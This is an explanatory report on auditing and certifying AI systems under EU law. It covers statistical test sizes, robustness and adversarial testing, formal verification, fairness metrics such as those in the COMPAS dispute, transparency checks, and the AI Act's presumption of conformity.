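An auditor needs to check many more cases when the dangerous error concerns something rare. To show that the software misses fewer than 1 per cent of scratches, the auditor needs 299 scratched parts. If one part in a hundred has a scratch, finding that many means checking about 30,000 parts. Showing that the software misses fewer than 1 scratch in 10,000 would mean checking about three million. Nessler and colleagues accept that large efforts are often inevitable, but they allow testers to draw more cases from critical areas, or to use some synthetic ones, if they can justify it mathematically. Random tests alone will rarely be enough for software whose errors can kill.

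### When the calculation fails

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. If the 300 photographs show 30 parts ten times each, software that misjudges a part in one photograph will probably misjudge it in the others too. In the worst case, the auditor has only 30 independent cases, and the rule of three gives an upper bound on the error rate of 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The calculation also assumes that someone knows the right answer for every case and that the developer does not change the software afterwards.

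Above all, the cases in use must come from the same domain, and in the same proportions, as the test cases. Suppose the software misjudges 0.5 per cent of blue parts and 3 per cent of red ones. In the factory with 80 per cent blue parts, its error rate is 1 per cent. In a factory with 80 per cent red parts, the same software has an error rate of 2.5 per cent. A larger test in the first factory would not have helped, because more cases reduce only the chance error in the estimate. If the second factory uses a paint or a camera that was absent from the test, the calculation gives no bound on the error rate there.

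An auditor can check whether the test data cover the stated domain. When a few measurements describe each case, Poretschkin and colleagues suggest dividing the range of possible values into a grid and checking that every cell contains data. This is impossible for photographs with millions of pixels, so when coverage can't be measured, they accept a reasoned argument that the data cover the domain.

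### Testing robustness

Random test cases mostly show how a system performs under ordinary conditions, so to find out how it performs under unusual ones, the auditor has to search deliberately for cases where it fails.

Shifted data are the mildest kind of trouble, since the cases are still of the right type but come from a different place or time. Schweighofer and colleagues mention leading image classifiers that did worse on newly collected photographs, even though the collectors had followed the original protocol. The scratch software should therefore face parts from a factory that supplied none of its training data. (Checking for shifts after the sale is a separate task.)

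To test robustness to noise, the auditor can add blur or dark patches to the photographs and measure how quickly performance falls, as Autischer and colleagues did with blurred faces. Such tests take little effort, but artificial noise can differ from real dirt on a lens. TÜV Austria's auditors have found developers imitating difficult operating conditions with image filters, so neither the training nor the test included the real conditions.

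Rare cases include inputs the system should handle but seldom meets, and inputs outside its domain that it should refuse. For inputs outside the domain, the Austrian catalogue requires the developer to list abnormal situations and collect test data for each. The developer uses one data set to set the alarm threshold and another to measure how often the system recognises the abnormal cases. The auditor also checks what happens after an alarm, such as whether a flagged part goes to a human inspector. A weakness of this method is that it does not test situations the developer has not thought of.

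A system can also estimate its own uncertainty and pass doubtful cases to a person. The auditor then needs to know how many cases it passes on, since a system can achieve a low error rate by passing on every difficult case and being scored only on the rest.

Deliberate attacks need a different kind of test, because an attacker searches for the system's weakest point. In a well-known demonstration, tiny changes to a photograph of a pig made a classifier label it an airliner. A random test would almost never include the right combination of changes. Keeping the model secret is not a reliable defence, because attacks that work on one model often work on others trained for the same task. Schweighofer and colleagues require the developer to identify likely attacks, consider defences and then test the system with current attack algorithms. A successful attack reveals a real weakness, but if all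 the attacks fail, the auditor knows only that the system withstood those particular ones. Attackers who design their methods around a specific defence have often broken it. The 2025 paper leaves some threats for later work, including poisoned training data and the misuse of language models.

### Tools that search for failures

Nobody can do this search by hand. Fraunhofer IAIS's *KI-Anwendungen systematisch prüfen und absichern*, a white paper from May 2023, presents several tools that automate parts of it. ScrutinAI lets an examiner sort and filter a model's results visually to find patterns in its mistakes. The RuleCreator looks for such patterns automatically in tables of data and expresses them as rules, for example that a speech system fails to understand men with a Frisian accent. AIBench compares several models over repeated test runs.

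A fuzzing tool creates test cases by changing an existing input at random, in a way that suits the application, and feeding the result to the model. It keeps the new input if the model gets it wrong, or if the input activates parts of the network that earlier tests had barely reached. The tool repeats this until it finds a critical error or the test budget runs out.

Fraunhofer IAIS suggests that the share of the network activated in this way could indicate when a test is sufficiently complete. That seems optimistic, since a test can activate the whole network without including any photographs of red parts. An auditor also cannot use failures found by fuzzing directly in the calculation above. If the tool finds 40 errors in 10,000 altered photographs, that does not mean the factory's error rate is 0.4 per cent, because the tool searched for errors instead of sampling the factory's parts.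 An auditor needs random cases to estimate how often the system fails, and also a search like fuzzing to find out how it fails.

The white paper distinguishes three depths of examination. The first relies on documents, the second adds technical tests by qualified examiners, and the third adds a structured argument that the developer has dealt with every AI risk. In 2023, such arguments were still a research topic for many AI models. Fraunhofer IAIS also recommends approval criteria for test tools. It makes such tools and so may have an interest in the criteria, but the recommendation is sound because a faulty tool could mislead every auditor who uses it.

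### What formal verification can prove

Even the best search covers only the cases it tests. For example, a program that reads handwritten digits might use images of 28 by 28 pixels. If each of the 784 pixels can stay the same or become one shade lighter or darker, a single image has more than 10³⁷⁴ versions. Testing them all is impossible, but formal verification can cover them with one proof.

A verification tool calculates, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain every value the network could produce for any permitted version of an image of a 7. If the score for "7" is the highest throughout that range, this proves that the network reads every permitted version correctly. The calculated ranges are usually wider than the true ones, so the first attempt is often inconclusive. Many tools then divide the problem into smaller ones and try again until they have a proof, find a version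 that the network misreads, or run out of time.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports how seven tools for verifying neural networks competed on 25 groups of problems, with a limit of six hours per group. Some tools can now handle many types of network, including transformers, the type behind today's language models. But the organisers still call neural network verification "an open problem". One team added a statistical method for larger networks because it scales better, although it provides only probabilistic guarantees.

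A reported proof can also be wrong. The organisers generally did not know the correct answers in advance. When two tools disagreed, the organisers accepted a claimed failure only if the tool produced an input on which the network actually failed. A faulty proof could therefore go unnoticed if no tool found such an input. The organisers deducted 150 points for a wrong result and gave 10 for a correct one, which is a good incentive to be careful but does not guarantee that a proof is correct. An auditor who relies on a proof should ask who has checked the tool that produced it.

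A larger limitation is that someone has to state the property mathematically, which is easy for "no pixel changes by more than eight shades" but not for "the same part, photographed from an awkward angle by a tired worker". A sticker on the part would also change some pixels by far more than eight shades, so the proof would not cover it. Fraunhofer IAIS considers it infeasible to verify formally that an AI module works correctly when the range of possible inputs is practically infinite. Each proof also covers only inputs close to a given one, so a proof for one photograph does not extend to the next.

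Auditors can partly overcome this last limitation by combining proofs with random sampling. Suppose an auditor draws 299 photographs at random, and the tool proves for each one that the software judges it correctly under every permitted small change. The auditor can then conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the same holds for more than 99 per cent of photographs in the domain. The auditor must count a photograph as a failure if the tool runs out of time on it, so this works only for networks that the tools can handle quickly.

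Fresz, Brajovic and Huber (2025), in *AI Certification*, summarise two earlier studies of practitioners' views on the problem. They conclude that certification will rely mainly on analysing how developers create AI systems, and that formal verification can help but is not a comprehensive solution. They are right about verification, but analysing the process cannot replace the 299 cases. The process matters because an auditor cannot tell from a test set whether the developers have tuned the system on it. The auditor can find out only from the developers' records or by collecting new cases.

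### The Austrian audit in practice

Winter and colleagues based the required evidence on the worst harm a system could do. The table summarizes their four levels, each of which includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Possible harm | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No injury, no loss of confidential data | The system meets the threshold on a representative test set not used in development |
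| 2 | Limited, temporary injury | A field test under realistic conditions with entirely new data |
| 3 | Death or lifelong injury | An independent third party supervises the field test |
| 4 | Many deaths, permanent environmental damage | Formal validation of all components |

In 2021, the catalogue covered only the first two levels, and only for systems that learn from examples with known answers. If the fourth level requires mathematical proof, few sizable neural networks could reach it even now.

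The catalogue contained about 200 requirements on software security, the AI's performance, ethics and data protection. The auditors reviewed documents, interviewed the people responsible and then inspected records such as test reports and measurements. From this description, they seem to have mainly checked the developer's tests rather than run their own. Winter and colleagues wrote that it was often more constructive to check that a process existed than to verify that it was correct. The later papers put much more weight on statistical tests, which is an improvement.

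The certificate also has no special legal status. TÜV AUSTRIA (2025) promotes its framework as a roadmap to legally compliant systems, but Schweighofer and colleagues state that it is not part of an accredited scheme and does not replace an assessment by a notified body. They expect the framework to meet the coming standards, but nobody can confirm this until the standards on accuracy and robustness are available. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) points out that the full catalogue is not public, so other auditors cannot use it directly. A buyer should therefore ask which domain the certificate covers, how many test cases were used and how many errors occurred.

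### Common faults

The Austrian auditors' experience is perhaps the most useful part of the 2025 paper, because many of the faults they describe would make a system look better than it is.

In the most deceptive of these, information from the test data leaks into the training. In a well-known case, developers building a model to detect pneumonia randomly divided 112,120 X-ray images from 30,805 patients, so the same patients appeared in both the training data and the data for checking the model. The model could recognise patients it had already seen instead of signs of the disease. When the developers later kept each patient's images together, the results were worse. Leakage also occurs when frames from one video end up in both the training and test data, or when a developer uses the whole data set to choose features before setting some of it aside for testing.

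Leaks can also be subtler. Suppose the recordings of one bird species come from a website that compresses its audio files, and those of another species come from a website that does not. A model can then tell the species apart by the compression without learning anything about birdsong. A random test set from the same recordings would not reveal this, however large it was. An auditor who sees surprisingly good results should check where the data came from and test the system on recordings from a new source.

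Another common fault is to define or test the domain too narrowly. The auditors mention systems that developers had trained and tested only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland but intended for use across Europe. The developer can either collect more data or restrict the certificate to those three countries. Restricting the certificate is cheaper, and it is honest if the seller also states the restriction in its advertising.

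Averages can also hide weak spots. Fraunhofer IAIS gives the example of a model that recognises most cars well but repeatedly fails on those of one colour. If 2 per cent of cars have that colour and the model misses all of them, it can still be 98 per cent accurate. Examiners can look for such gaps by labelling the test images with properties that people understand, such as colour, and calculating the results for each group. Because real images often lack these labels, developers frequently use computer-generated images instead, but the model may not treat real cars in the same way.

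To show an error rate below 1 per cent for each of five car colours, an auditor needs a separate sample of at least 299 cases for each colour, or 1,495 in all. The 299 cases that were enough for the average error rate would include only about six cars of the colour that the model cannot detect.

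## Evidence for fairness and transparency

An auditor can compare a system's errors for two groups of people much as they would for cars of two colours. Everyone agrees that the system should recognise cars of both colours equally well, but there are several reasonable ideas of equal treatment for people, and a system often cannot satisfy them all. Sellers use the word "transparent" for at least four different claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

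### Selection rates, error rates and calibration

Suppose a benefits office uses a tool that flags claims likely to contain errors. An official then checks the flagged claims by hand, which delays payment. An auditor wants to know whether the tool treats two groups of claimants, A and B, fairly.

Equal selection rates mean that the tool flags the same share of claims in both groups. Equal error rates mean that it flags the same share of correct claims (the false-positive rate) and overlooks the same share of faulty ones (the miss rate) in both groups. Calibration requires the score behind the flag to match the actual share of faulty claims in each group. A related measure, equal positive predictive value, requires the same share of flagged claims to be faulty in both groups.

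A claimant who filled in the form correctly cares most about the false-positive rate, while an official who has to act on flags wants them to be equally reliable for everyone. A tool that flagged claims at random would pass a test of equal selection rates, because those rates don't depend on whether the flags are right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers equal selection rates suitable for employment and admissions, where the law may require equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting crime. The five-point limit for the hiring tool in an earlier section applied to error rates, because it compared only qualified applicants.

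### Why the measures conflict

The conflict became famous through COMPAS, American software that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had rated black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova analysed the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both claims were right. In these records, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white ones had reoffended. When reoffending rates differ like this, a rating that is equally reliable for both groups must produce unequal error rates.

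The reason is an equation that links the four quantities. If *p* is the base rate, here the share of claims that contain errors, and PPV is the positive predictive value, then:

false-positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − miss rate)

Suppose half of the claims in group A are faulty, compared with a fifth in group B. In both groups, 80 per cent of the claims the tool flags are faulty, and it misses 20 per cent of the faulty claims. The table gives the results for 1,000 claims from each group.

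| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with errors | 500 | 200 |
| Faulty claims flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Faulty claims missed | 100 | 40 |
| Correct claims flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Positive predictive value | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Miss rate | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| False-positive rate | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

A claimant in group A who made no mistake is four times as likely to wait for the money as one in group B. This difference follows from the groups' different base rates, and can arise even if nobody programmed it or trained the tool badly. As long as flags are equally reliable and miss rates are equal in both groups, the difference disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool never flags a correct claim.

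Every repair the office could make to the tool has a drawback. To bring group A's false-positive rate down to 5 per cent while keeping flags equally reliable, the tool would have to miss 80 per cent of the faulty claims in that group. Chouldechova found that COMPAS's miss rate for black defendants would similarly have had to rise to around 70 per cent. Equal selection rates would also produce errors. If the office flagged 350 claims in each group, it would flag at least 150 correct claims in group B and miss at least 150 faulty ones in group A, even if it knew which claims were faulty.

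The office could also let the reliability of a flag differ between the groups, for instance by using a different cut-off score for each. Chouldechova thinks this may be the best approach in some cases, though it may or may not be legal. Flagging another 120 correct claims in group B would also equalise the false-positive rates, at 20 per cent, but it would help nobody in group A. A certificate should report the rate for each group, because reporting only the gap would make this change look like an improvement.

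In practice, the conflict is often milder than the equation suggests, because it arises from requiring exact equality. Chouldechova found that permitting even a small difference in positive predictive value allows a wide range of error rates. A system can therefore sometimes satisfy a criterion on more than one measure if the tolerances are sensible.

### What a fairness certificate has to name

In their 2020 list of questions for a system certificate, Heesen and colleagues ask whether the predictions are "well calibrated". Extending the example shows why this is not enough. Suppose the tool gives every flagged claim a score of 80 per cent, the other claims in group A a score of 20 per cent, and the other claims in group B a score of 5 per cent. All these scores match the actual error rates, since 100 of the 500 unflagged claims in group A and 40 of the 800 in group B contain errors. The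 auditor would have to answer yes, although the false-positive rates are still 20 and 5 per cent. Heesen and colleagues also ask more generally whether the system is free of discrimination, which would let an auditor object to the gap, but they do not say which measure should decide.

Poretschkin and colleagues list 19 definitions of fairness in their catalogue. The developer has to choose one or more, justify the choice for the intended use, explain what happens if the chosen definitions conflict, and set a target range for each. The developer must also explain which unequal treatment is acceptable. An insurer might reasonably charge by age, for example, but not set car premiums by sex. Separate measures cover bias in the training data. The catalogue requires tests of the trained model on new data and of the complete application, because the surrounding software can turn fair scores into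 unfair outcomes, for instance by applying a badly chosen cut-off.

This is a good procedure, but a developer who can choose from 19 definitions can probably find one that its product meets. When auditing the developer's process, an auditor can reduce this risk by checking dated records to see whether the developer chose the definition before it knew the system's test results.

The auditor has little outside help in judging the choice of fairness measure. *Standardizing fairness-evaluation procedures*, a study of credit checks for small personal loans, finds that auditors struggle to reach a verdict because there are many indicators of fairness and no criteria for choosing among them in a particular field. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) proposes a dashboard that displays four measures, including equal selection rates and equal error rates. The user explicitly selects the one that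 suits the application, and a disclaimer warns that fairness metrics are relative. Displaying several measures is better than displaying one because it makes a convenient choice easier to notice. However, the four do not include calibration, the measure Northpointe relied on in the COMPAS dispute.

A certificate also has to state whether its figures compare people in similar circumstances. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk COMPAS rating were 2.6 times as high for black people as for white people. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high. Both figures are correct, but a seller would prefer to print the lower one.

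For the benefits tool, an honest certificate might read: "Of claims without errors, the tool flagged 20 per cent from group A and 5 per cent from group B." It would also give the cut-off score, the origin of the test cases and the limit. These details would give a reader grounds to disagree with the certifier about whether the tool is fair, which a certificate that only called it "fair" would not.

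### How precisely an auditor can measure a gap

Suppose an auditor tests 500 correct claims from each group and the tool flags about 20 per cent in both. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 500) ≈ 0.05

The measured gap is therefore uncertain by about 5 percentage points in either direction. If the auditor finds a gap of 3 points, the true gap could be as large as 8 points, or group B could be slightly worse off. To reduce the margin to 1 point, the auditor would need about 12,300 correct claims from each group.

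The same uncertainty affects the hiring tool from the earlier section, which failed its five-point limit with a measured gap of 7 points among 1,000 qualified men and 1,000 qualified women. The true gap could be anywhere between about 3 and 11 points, so the tool may in fact meet the limit. The criterion has to specify whether this uncertainty counts for or against the maker. If a certificate is to attest that the gap is below five points, it should count against the maker, and the tool should pass only if the whole range lies below the limit. With 1,000 people in each group, the measured gap would have to be about 0.7 points or less. Makers who find this too strict can pay for a larger test, which would narrow the range and allow a larger measured gap to pass.

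Testing small groups takes a larger random sample. If a group files 5 per cent of all claims and a fifth of its claims are faulty, an auditor has to draw about 12,500 claims at random to find 500 correct ones from that group. The auditor can find 500 with a smaller sample by deliberately drawing more of it from the group. This is legitimate because the auditor calculates each group's error rates separately, but it requires knowing who belongs to the group.

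### Sensitive data and Article 4a

The German equality act lists ethnic origin, sex, religion or ideology, disability, age and sexual identity as grounds of discrimination. An office that does not record its claimants' ethnic origin cannot calculate a false-positive rate for each ethnic group. A tool can still discriminate after ethnic origin is removed from its inputs, because it may infer much of that information from a name or a postcode. Removing the information can also make discrimination harder to find, since nobody can then sort the results by group. Estimating people's origin with another AI system, as in the emotion recognition study, adds that system's errors to the test.

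EU data protection law normally forbids processing "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so an auditor can compare men with women under the ordinary rules. The AI Act has an exception for the special categories. The July 2026 amendment widened the exception and moved it to a new Article 4a.

Under this article, the provider of a high-risk system may exceptionally process such data to the extent strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must protect the data with state-of-the-art measures, including pseudonymisation, limit their re-use, control who sees them and give no other party access. It must also record why it needed the data, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention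 period has ended, whichever comes first.

Before the amendment, only providers of high-risk systems could use the exception. Now deployers of these systems can use it too, as can providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, if the possible bias is likely to endanger health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The European Union explains in a recital that deployers can also cause bias, and it mentions tools that assess applications for public permits. The extension is sensible, because an employer or a benefits office often has better data on results than the company that made the software. But Article 4a expressly creates no duty for these additional users to look for bias, so they can leave their results unexamined unless another law requires a test.

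Read literally, the ban on access by other parties prevents the provider from giving an outside auditor a file that links claimants' ethnic origin to the tool's decisions. A notified body could argue that its statutory right to see test data takes precedence, but the article includes no explicit exception for this. A certifier working under a voluntary scheme has no such right. It could write the test program itself, watch the provider run it and take away only the totals, but it would have to check by other means that the file was genuine.

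The certifier could instead collect its own test data. Article 4a covers only providers and deployers, so the certifier would need another legal basis, such as the explicit consent of the people concerned. Volunteers may differ from ordinary claimants, which weakens the result. The certifier could also avoid using personal data by testing the tool on pairs of invented claims that differ only in the claimant's name. These pairs can show that the tool reacts to names, but an auditor cannot calculate real error rates from them.

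The duty to delete the data also makes a test hard to repeat, because the original file may no longer exist when a certifier returns a year later. The provider should therefore keep the totals, the test program and a description of how it drew the sample, none of which has to identify anyone.

### What no measure settles

All these measures compare the tool's output with a record of what happened, and the record may be wrong. Chouldechova points out that the COMPAS data record only the reoffenders whom the authorities caught. According to FBI figures quoted in the study, American police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. If the police catch offenders from one group more often than from the other, the measured error rates can be misleading.

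The benefits example could have the same fault. Suppose half of the claims in both groups contain errors, but past officials found every error in group A, which they checked thoroughly, and only 40 per cent of those in group B. The records would then show base rates of 50 and 20 per cent, as in the table, although the true rate is the same for both groups. The auditor could calculate every figure correctly and still certify a tool that reproduces the bias in the old inspections. To discover this, someone would have to check a random sample of claims from both groups equally thoroughly.

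Even with perfect records, the office has to decide whether it is fairer for the tool to look for every error or only for costly ones. People with irregular incomes may make more mistakes because the form is badly designed for them. If so, a tool that predicts errors accurately and sends these people to the back of the queue penalises them for the form's poor design.

The consequence of a flag matters just as much. The high false-positive rate in group A would be a serious disadvantage if flagged claimants had to wait six weeks, but it might be a mild advantage if they received a phone call offering help with the form. Chouldechova notes a similar difference between tools that lead to stricter penalties and those that help authorities decide who should receive support. An auditor can't determine this from the error rates and has to find out what the office does with a flag. A certifier has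 no special authority to decide how much delay the office may impose on honest claimants to find faulty claims, because that is a political question.

### Four claims behind the word "transparent"

Poretschkin and colleagues use "transparency" for the inner workings of a system and cover informing people about the AI under a separate heading. Other lists combine the two. An auditor avoids confusion by testing four claims separately.

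| Claim | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| People know that they face an AI system | Inspection of what they see and hear | Whether they understood the notice |
| The documentation is complete | Document review | Whether the contents are true |
| Someone can trace a decision | Logs and repeated runs | Why the model gave that result |
| Users understand the explanation | Tests with users | Whether the explanation is correct |

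The inspector can check whether people are told about the AI by completing an application on both a phone and a computer and seeing whether a notice appears before anything is submitted. A sentence deep in the terms of use should not count. Poretschkin and colleagues also want people to be told what the system is for, how they can complain and whether they can have a person handle their case instead. Much of this is outside the vendor's control. The maker of a hiring tool can supply a notice, but each employer decides whether to display it, so a certificate for the software alone cannot attest that applicants are informed.

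The reviewer needs a list of required contents to judge whether the documentation is complete. Poretschkin and colleagues have the developer define completeness for the particular application and review the user manual at least once a year. A reviewer should also compare some of the documentation's statements with the system itself, since a complete manual may describe an earlier version.

An auditor can test traceability by drawing past decisions at random and asking the operator to reconstruct them. The logs and archives should contain the input, the model version, the score and what a person did with it. The auditor can then run the archived version on the same input to check that it gives the same score. If 59 randomly drawn decisions all pass, the auditor can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the operator can reconstruct more than 95 per cent of its decisions. Reconstructing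 a decision is useful when someone complains or sues, but it does not explain to a rejected job applicant why her CV received a particular score.

The claim that users understand an explanation is the hardest of the four to test, and vendors are often tempted to settle it with a satisfaction survey. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI Systems* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2018) matches evaluation methods to an explanation's purpose and audience. A chart that helps a developer find a fault may be useless to an applicant. The auditor therefore has to test the explanation with the kind of people who will use it, on the task they need it for.

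Suppose an auditor shows 100 recruiters only the hiring tool's scores and another 100 the scores with explanations. Both groups see the same applicants, including ten whom the tool has scored wrongly. If the recruiters without explanations notice four of the mistakes on average and those with explanations notice seven, the explanations help. If those with explanations notice only two, the explanations have made them trust the tool more where it was wrong, even if they liked having the explanations.

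### When a plausible explanation is wrong

Some models can be explained by showing their calculation. Poretschkin and colleagues give the example of a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the products. Anyone can see which input lowered a score, provided the inputs mean something to people. Deep neural networks can't be read this way, so developers often add a second program that explains the outputs afterwards.

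One such program is a surrogate, a simple model that developers train to imitate the complex one. A method called LIME builds a surrogate for a single decision. It makes many altered versions of the CV, for instance by removing words, and runs each through the hiring tool. It then fits a simple formula to the resulting scores, giving more importance to the versions closest to the original. The weights in this formula are the explanation, such as "minus 12 points for lack of management experience".

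The explanation the applicant reads describes the surrogate formula rather than the tool itself. The formula may fit the tool's behaviour badly, or the altered CVs may be unlike any the tool would receive in practice. Inputs that usually occur together are a particular problem. If most applicants without management experience also have career breaks, a surrogate can almost perfectly imitate a tool that penalises career breaks while attributing the low scores to missing management experience. Recruiters would find this false explanation more convincing than the true one, because they expect management experience to count. The same caution applies to the reasons a language model writes out, which can be sensible but have little to do with how it reached the score.

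Auditors can test an explanation by changing the details it gives as reasons for a score and checking how the score changes. Suppose an explanation attributes 12 points of a CV's low score to a lack of management experience. If adding that experience raises the score by only 1 point, but removing a career break raises it by 11, the explanation was wrong and concealed possible discrimination. Auditors should repeat this test on many CVs and compare the results with the effect of changing details chosen at random, because a good explanation should identify the details that affect the score most.

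This test can also mislead. If a CV shows both a career break and a lack of management experience, and either is enough to lower the score, changing only one of them leaves the score the same, although both matter. The auditors therefore have to change some details together as well as one at a time, and keep the altered CVs realistic.

In another test, the developers train a copy of the tool to mark down everyone with a career break, and the auditors check whether the explanation program reports this fault. The auditors can also replace the tool's learned parameters with random numbers. If the explanations hardly change, they cannot have described what the tool had learned. Passing these tests does not prove that every explanation is right, but failing any of them is a good reason to withhold a certificate that mentions explanations.

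When a decision seriously affects people, it is worth asking whether the developer needed an opaque model. Poretschkin and colleagues warn that an interpretable model may perform less well. But if a linear credit score is nearly as accurate as a neural network, the lender can use the linear score and tell a rejected applicant the true reason, and the auditor has far less to test.

### A tool for assessing fairness, explainability and performance together

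Laws and standards give auditors little guidance on which tests to use. *AI Assessment in Practice*, which presents a certification scheme, describes the same problem and identifies 95 technical methods for assessing transparency, explainability, reliability and related properties. Few companies have staff who could choose well among them.

Von Zahn and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating AI Conformity*, proposed a framework meant to make it manageable to assess fairness, explainability and performance. They interviewed experts, derived requirements and design principles from the answers, and built a software prototype that automates part of the assessment. It is also meant to help the people responsible for an AI system communicate with outsiders such as regulators. In the interviews, the experts imagined being responsible for a fraud detection model at a financial company. One worried that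 an auditor might interpret "explainability" differently from the company.

Under the resulting principles, users should be able to adapt an assessment to the use case and their role, apply common metrics, and save and share the settings. The tool should show fairness and explainability alongside performance, so that a manager can see how much improving one worsens another. It should also present several views of the result, summarise it in simple quality labels, let users explore what would happen if they changed something, and repeat the assessment as data and laws change.

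Von Zahn and colleagues evaluated the framework in five focus groups. The experts in the last two groups also answered a short survey on a scale from 1 to 3. On average, they rated the importance of the requirements and principles at 2.6 and their implementation in the prototype somewhat lower, at 2.3. The what-if function scored lowest on both, at 2.4 and 2.0. These ratings are opinions about a tool, so they do not show whether companies that use it detect more unfair systems, or whether two assessors would reach the same verdict about the same system.

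Quality labels need particular caution because readers can misinterpret them. The Lamarr Institute's *AI Labels* describes a user study in which participants liked the simple presentation, but some misunderstood the term "robustness", the weighting of the metrics and the overall score. Participants suggested adding letter grades, an explanation on the back, or an interactive version for different audiences. For the benefits tool, a single green label for fairness could be based on flags that are equally reliable for both groups, and hide that honest claimants in group A wait four times as often as those in the other group. Giving the false-positive rate for each group would show this difference and take up hardly more space.

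## What a certificate can say about legal compliance

An auditor can establish that a tool wrongly flags 20 per cent of honest claimants in one group and 5 per cent in another. The courts decide whether that difference is lawful, and no certificate binds them. But most disputes never reach court, and before that point the right documents can make it much easier for a provider to show that it has complied with the AI Act.

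### The presumption of conformity

Authorities presume that a system complies with the AI Act as far as it follows harmonised standards cited in the Official Journal. Bisconti and Galisai describe this as a shift in the burden of evidence. The provider must still comply with the law, but it no longer has to justify each part of its method.

A provider that follows a cited standard benefits from this presumption even if no certifier has assessed it. A certificate for that standard only adds independent evidence that the provider followed it. A certificate based on a private catalogue does not create this presumption.

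According to the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40* page, a provider may also follow only part of a standard, and is then presumed to comply with the requirements that part covers. Suppose a future standard on data covers both the origin of the data and tests for bias. A provider that follows only the rules on origin must find another way to prove that its bias tests are adequate. This is legal because harmonised standards are voluntary, but a provider of a biometric system that followed only part of a standard would lose the option of assessing itself.

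Even a provider that follows the whole standard has to check the standard's annex to see which parts of the law the standard covers. Bisconti and Galisai warn that a vague annex weakens the presumption of conformity and makes lawsuits more likely.

EN 18286, the only AI standard cited so far, concerns quality management, which the Act regulates in Section 3 of its chapter on high-risk systems. But Article 40(1) grants the presumption of conformity only for the requirements in Section 2, which concern matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. Read literally, it gives EN 18286 no presumption. A sentence added to Article 40 in 2026 refers to a presumption for both sections, so lawmakers evidently think the standard does provide one. A court would probably agree, but a cautious provider should keep its own proof that its quality management meets the Act.

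### How an authority can challenge the presumption

The simplest argument an authority can make is that the provider did not follow the standard. For example, if the standard requires tests on people who resemble the system's future users, and a lender's scoring software was tested only on existing customers, the presumption never applied. The authority can also argue that the standard does not cover the requirement in dispute.

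If the provider followed a standard that covers the requirement, the authority needs evidence that the system breaks the law anyway. For example, the authority might repeat the provider's tests on new data and find far more errors than the provider documented. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 79* page, an authority that finds a violation requires the provider to correct the system, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If the provider does too little, the authority can provisionally restrict or ban the system.

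The European Commission explains in its reply to the European Ombudsman that when the standard itself is at fault, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference to the standard in the Official Journal.

An authority can act even against a system that complies with the Act. Under *Article 82*, as published by the European Commission, the authority must first evaluate the system and consult the national body responsible for protecting fundamental rights. If it finds the system still endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest, it must require the company responsible to remove the danger. The company must correct every affected system it has supplied in the EU, and the Commission reviews whether the national measure was justified.

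This power could matter if most lenders in a country bought the same credit-scoring system. A person the system wrongly rejected might then be unable to borrow anywhere. No test of the software would reveal this danger, because it depends on how many lenders use the software.

### The papers the Act requires

With or without a standard, the provider of a high-risk system has to produce documents that others can check. The table lists the main ones.

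| Document | Main contents | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Purpose, design, data, tests and standards applied | Checking whether the evidence supports the claim of compliance |
| Risk management records | Foreseeable risks, including misuse, and the measures against them | Finding out which dangers the provider knew about and accepted |
| Logs | Events the system records automatically in use | Reconstructing what happened |
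| Instructions for use | Purpose, accuracy, limits and human oversight | Judging whether the deployer used the system as intended |
| Declaration of conformity | A signed statement that the system complies | Holding a named company to its word |

The technical documentation must be clear enough for an authority or notified body to judge the system from it. The 2026 amendment requires notified bodies to accept the simplified form that smaller companies may use.

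The provider takes responsibility for the system's compliance by signing the declaration of conformity. If the system processes personal data, the declaration must also state that the system complies with data protection law. That is a bold statement for a software company, because whether the processing is lawful often depends on how the customer uses the software.

Providers must keep the technical documentation and the declaration for ten years, but the minimum for logs is only six months. Someone who learns a year later that software may have harmed them could find that the record of their case has been deleted. Other laws may require longer storage, especially for banks, while data protection law may limit how long a company can keep personal data. A provider should therefore set a retention period for each type of log and record its reasons.

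### Why fundamental rights are hard to certify

Certificates work well for requirements on the system itself, such as whether it records events. Compliance with fundamental rights is harder to certify because a court usually has to weigh one person's rights against someone else's reasons for interfering with them. The court asks whether the interference has a legitimate aim and helps to achieve it, whether a milder measure would be enough, and whether the burden on the person is reasonable. The answers can differ for two users of identical software.

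In 2020, a court in The Hague stopped the use of SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined personal records from different agencies to find people likely to commit benefit fraud. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but ruled that the law behind SyRI did not balance that aim fairly against people's right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. A certificate of SyRI's accuracy in predicting fraud would not have addressed that objection.

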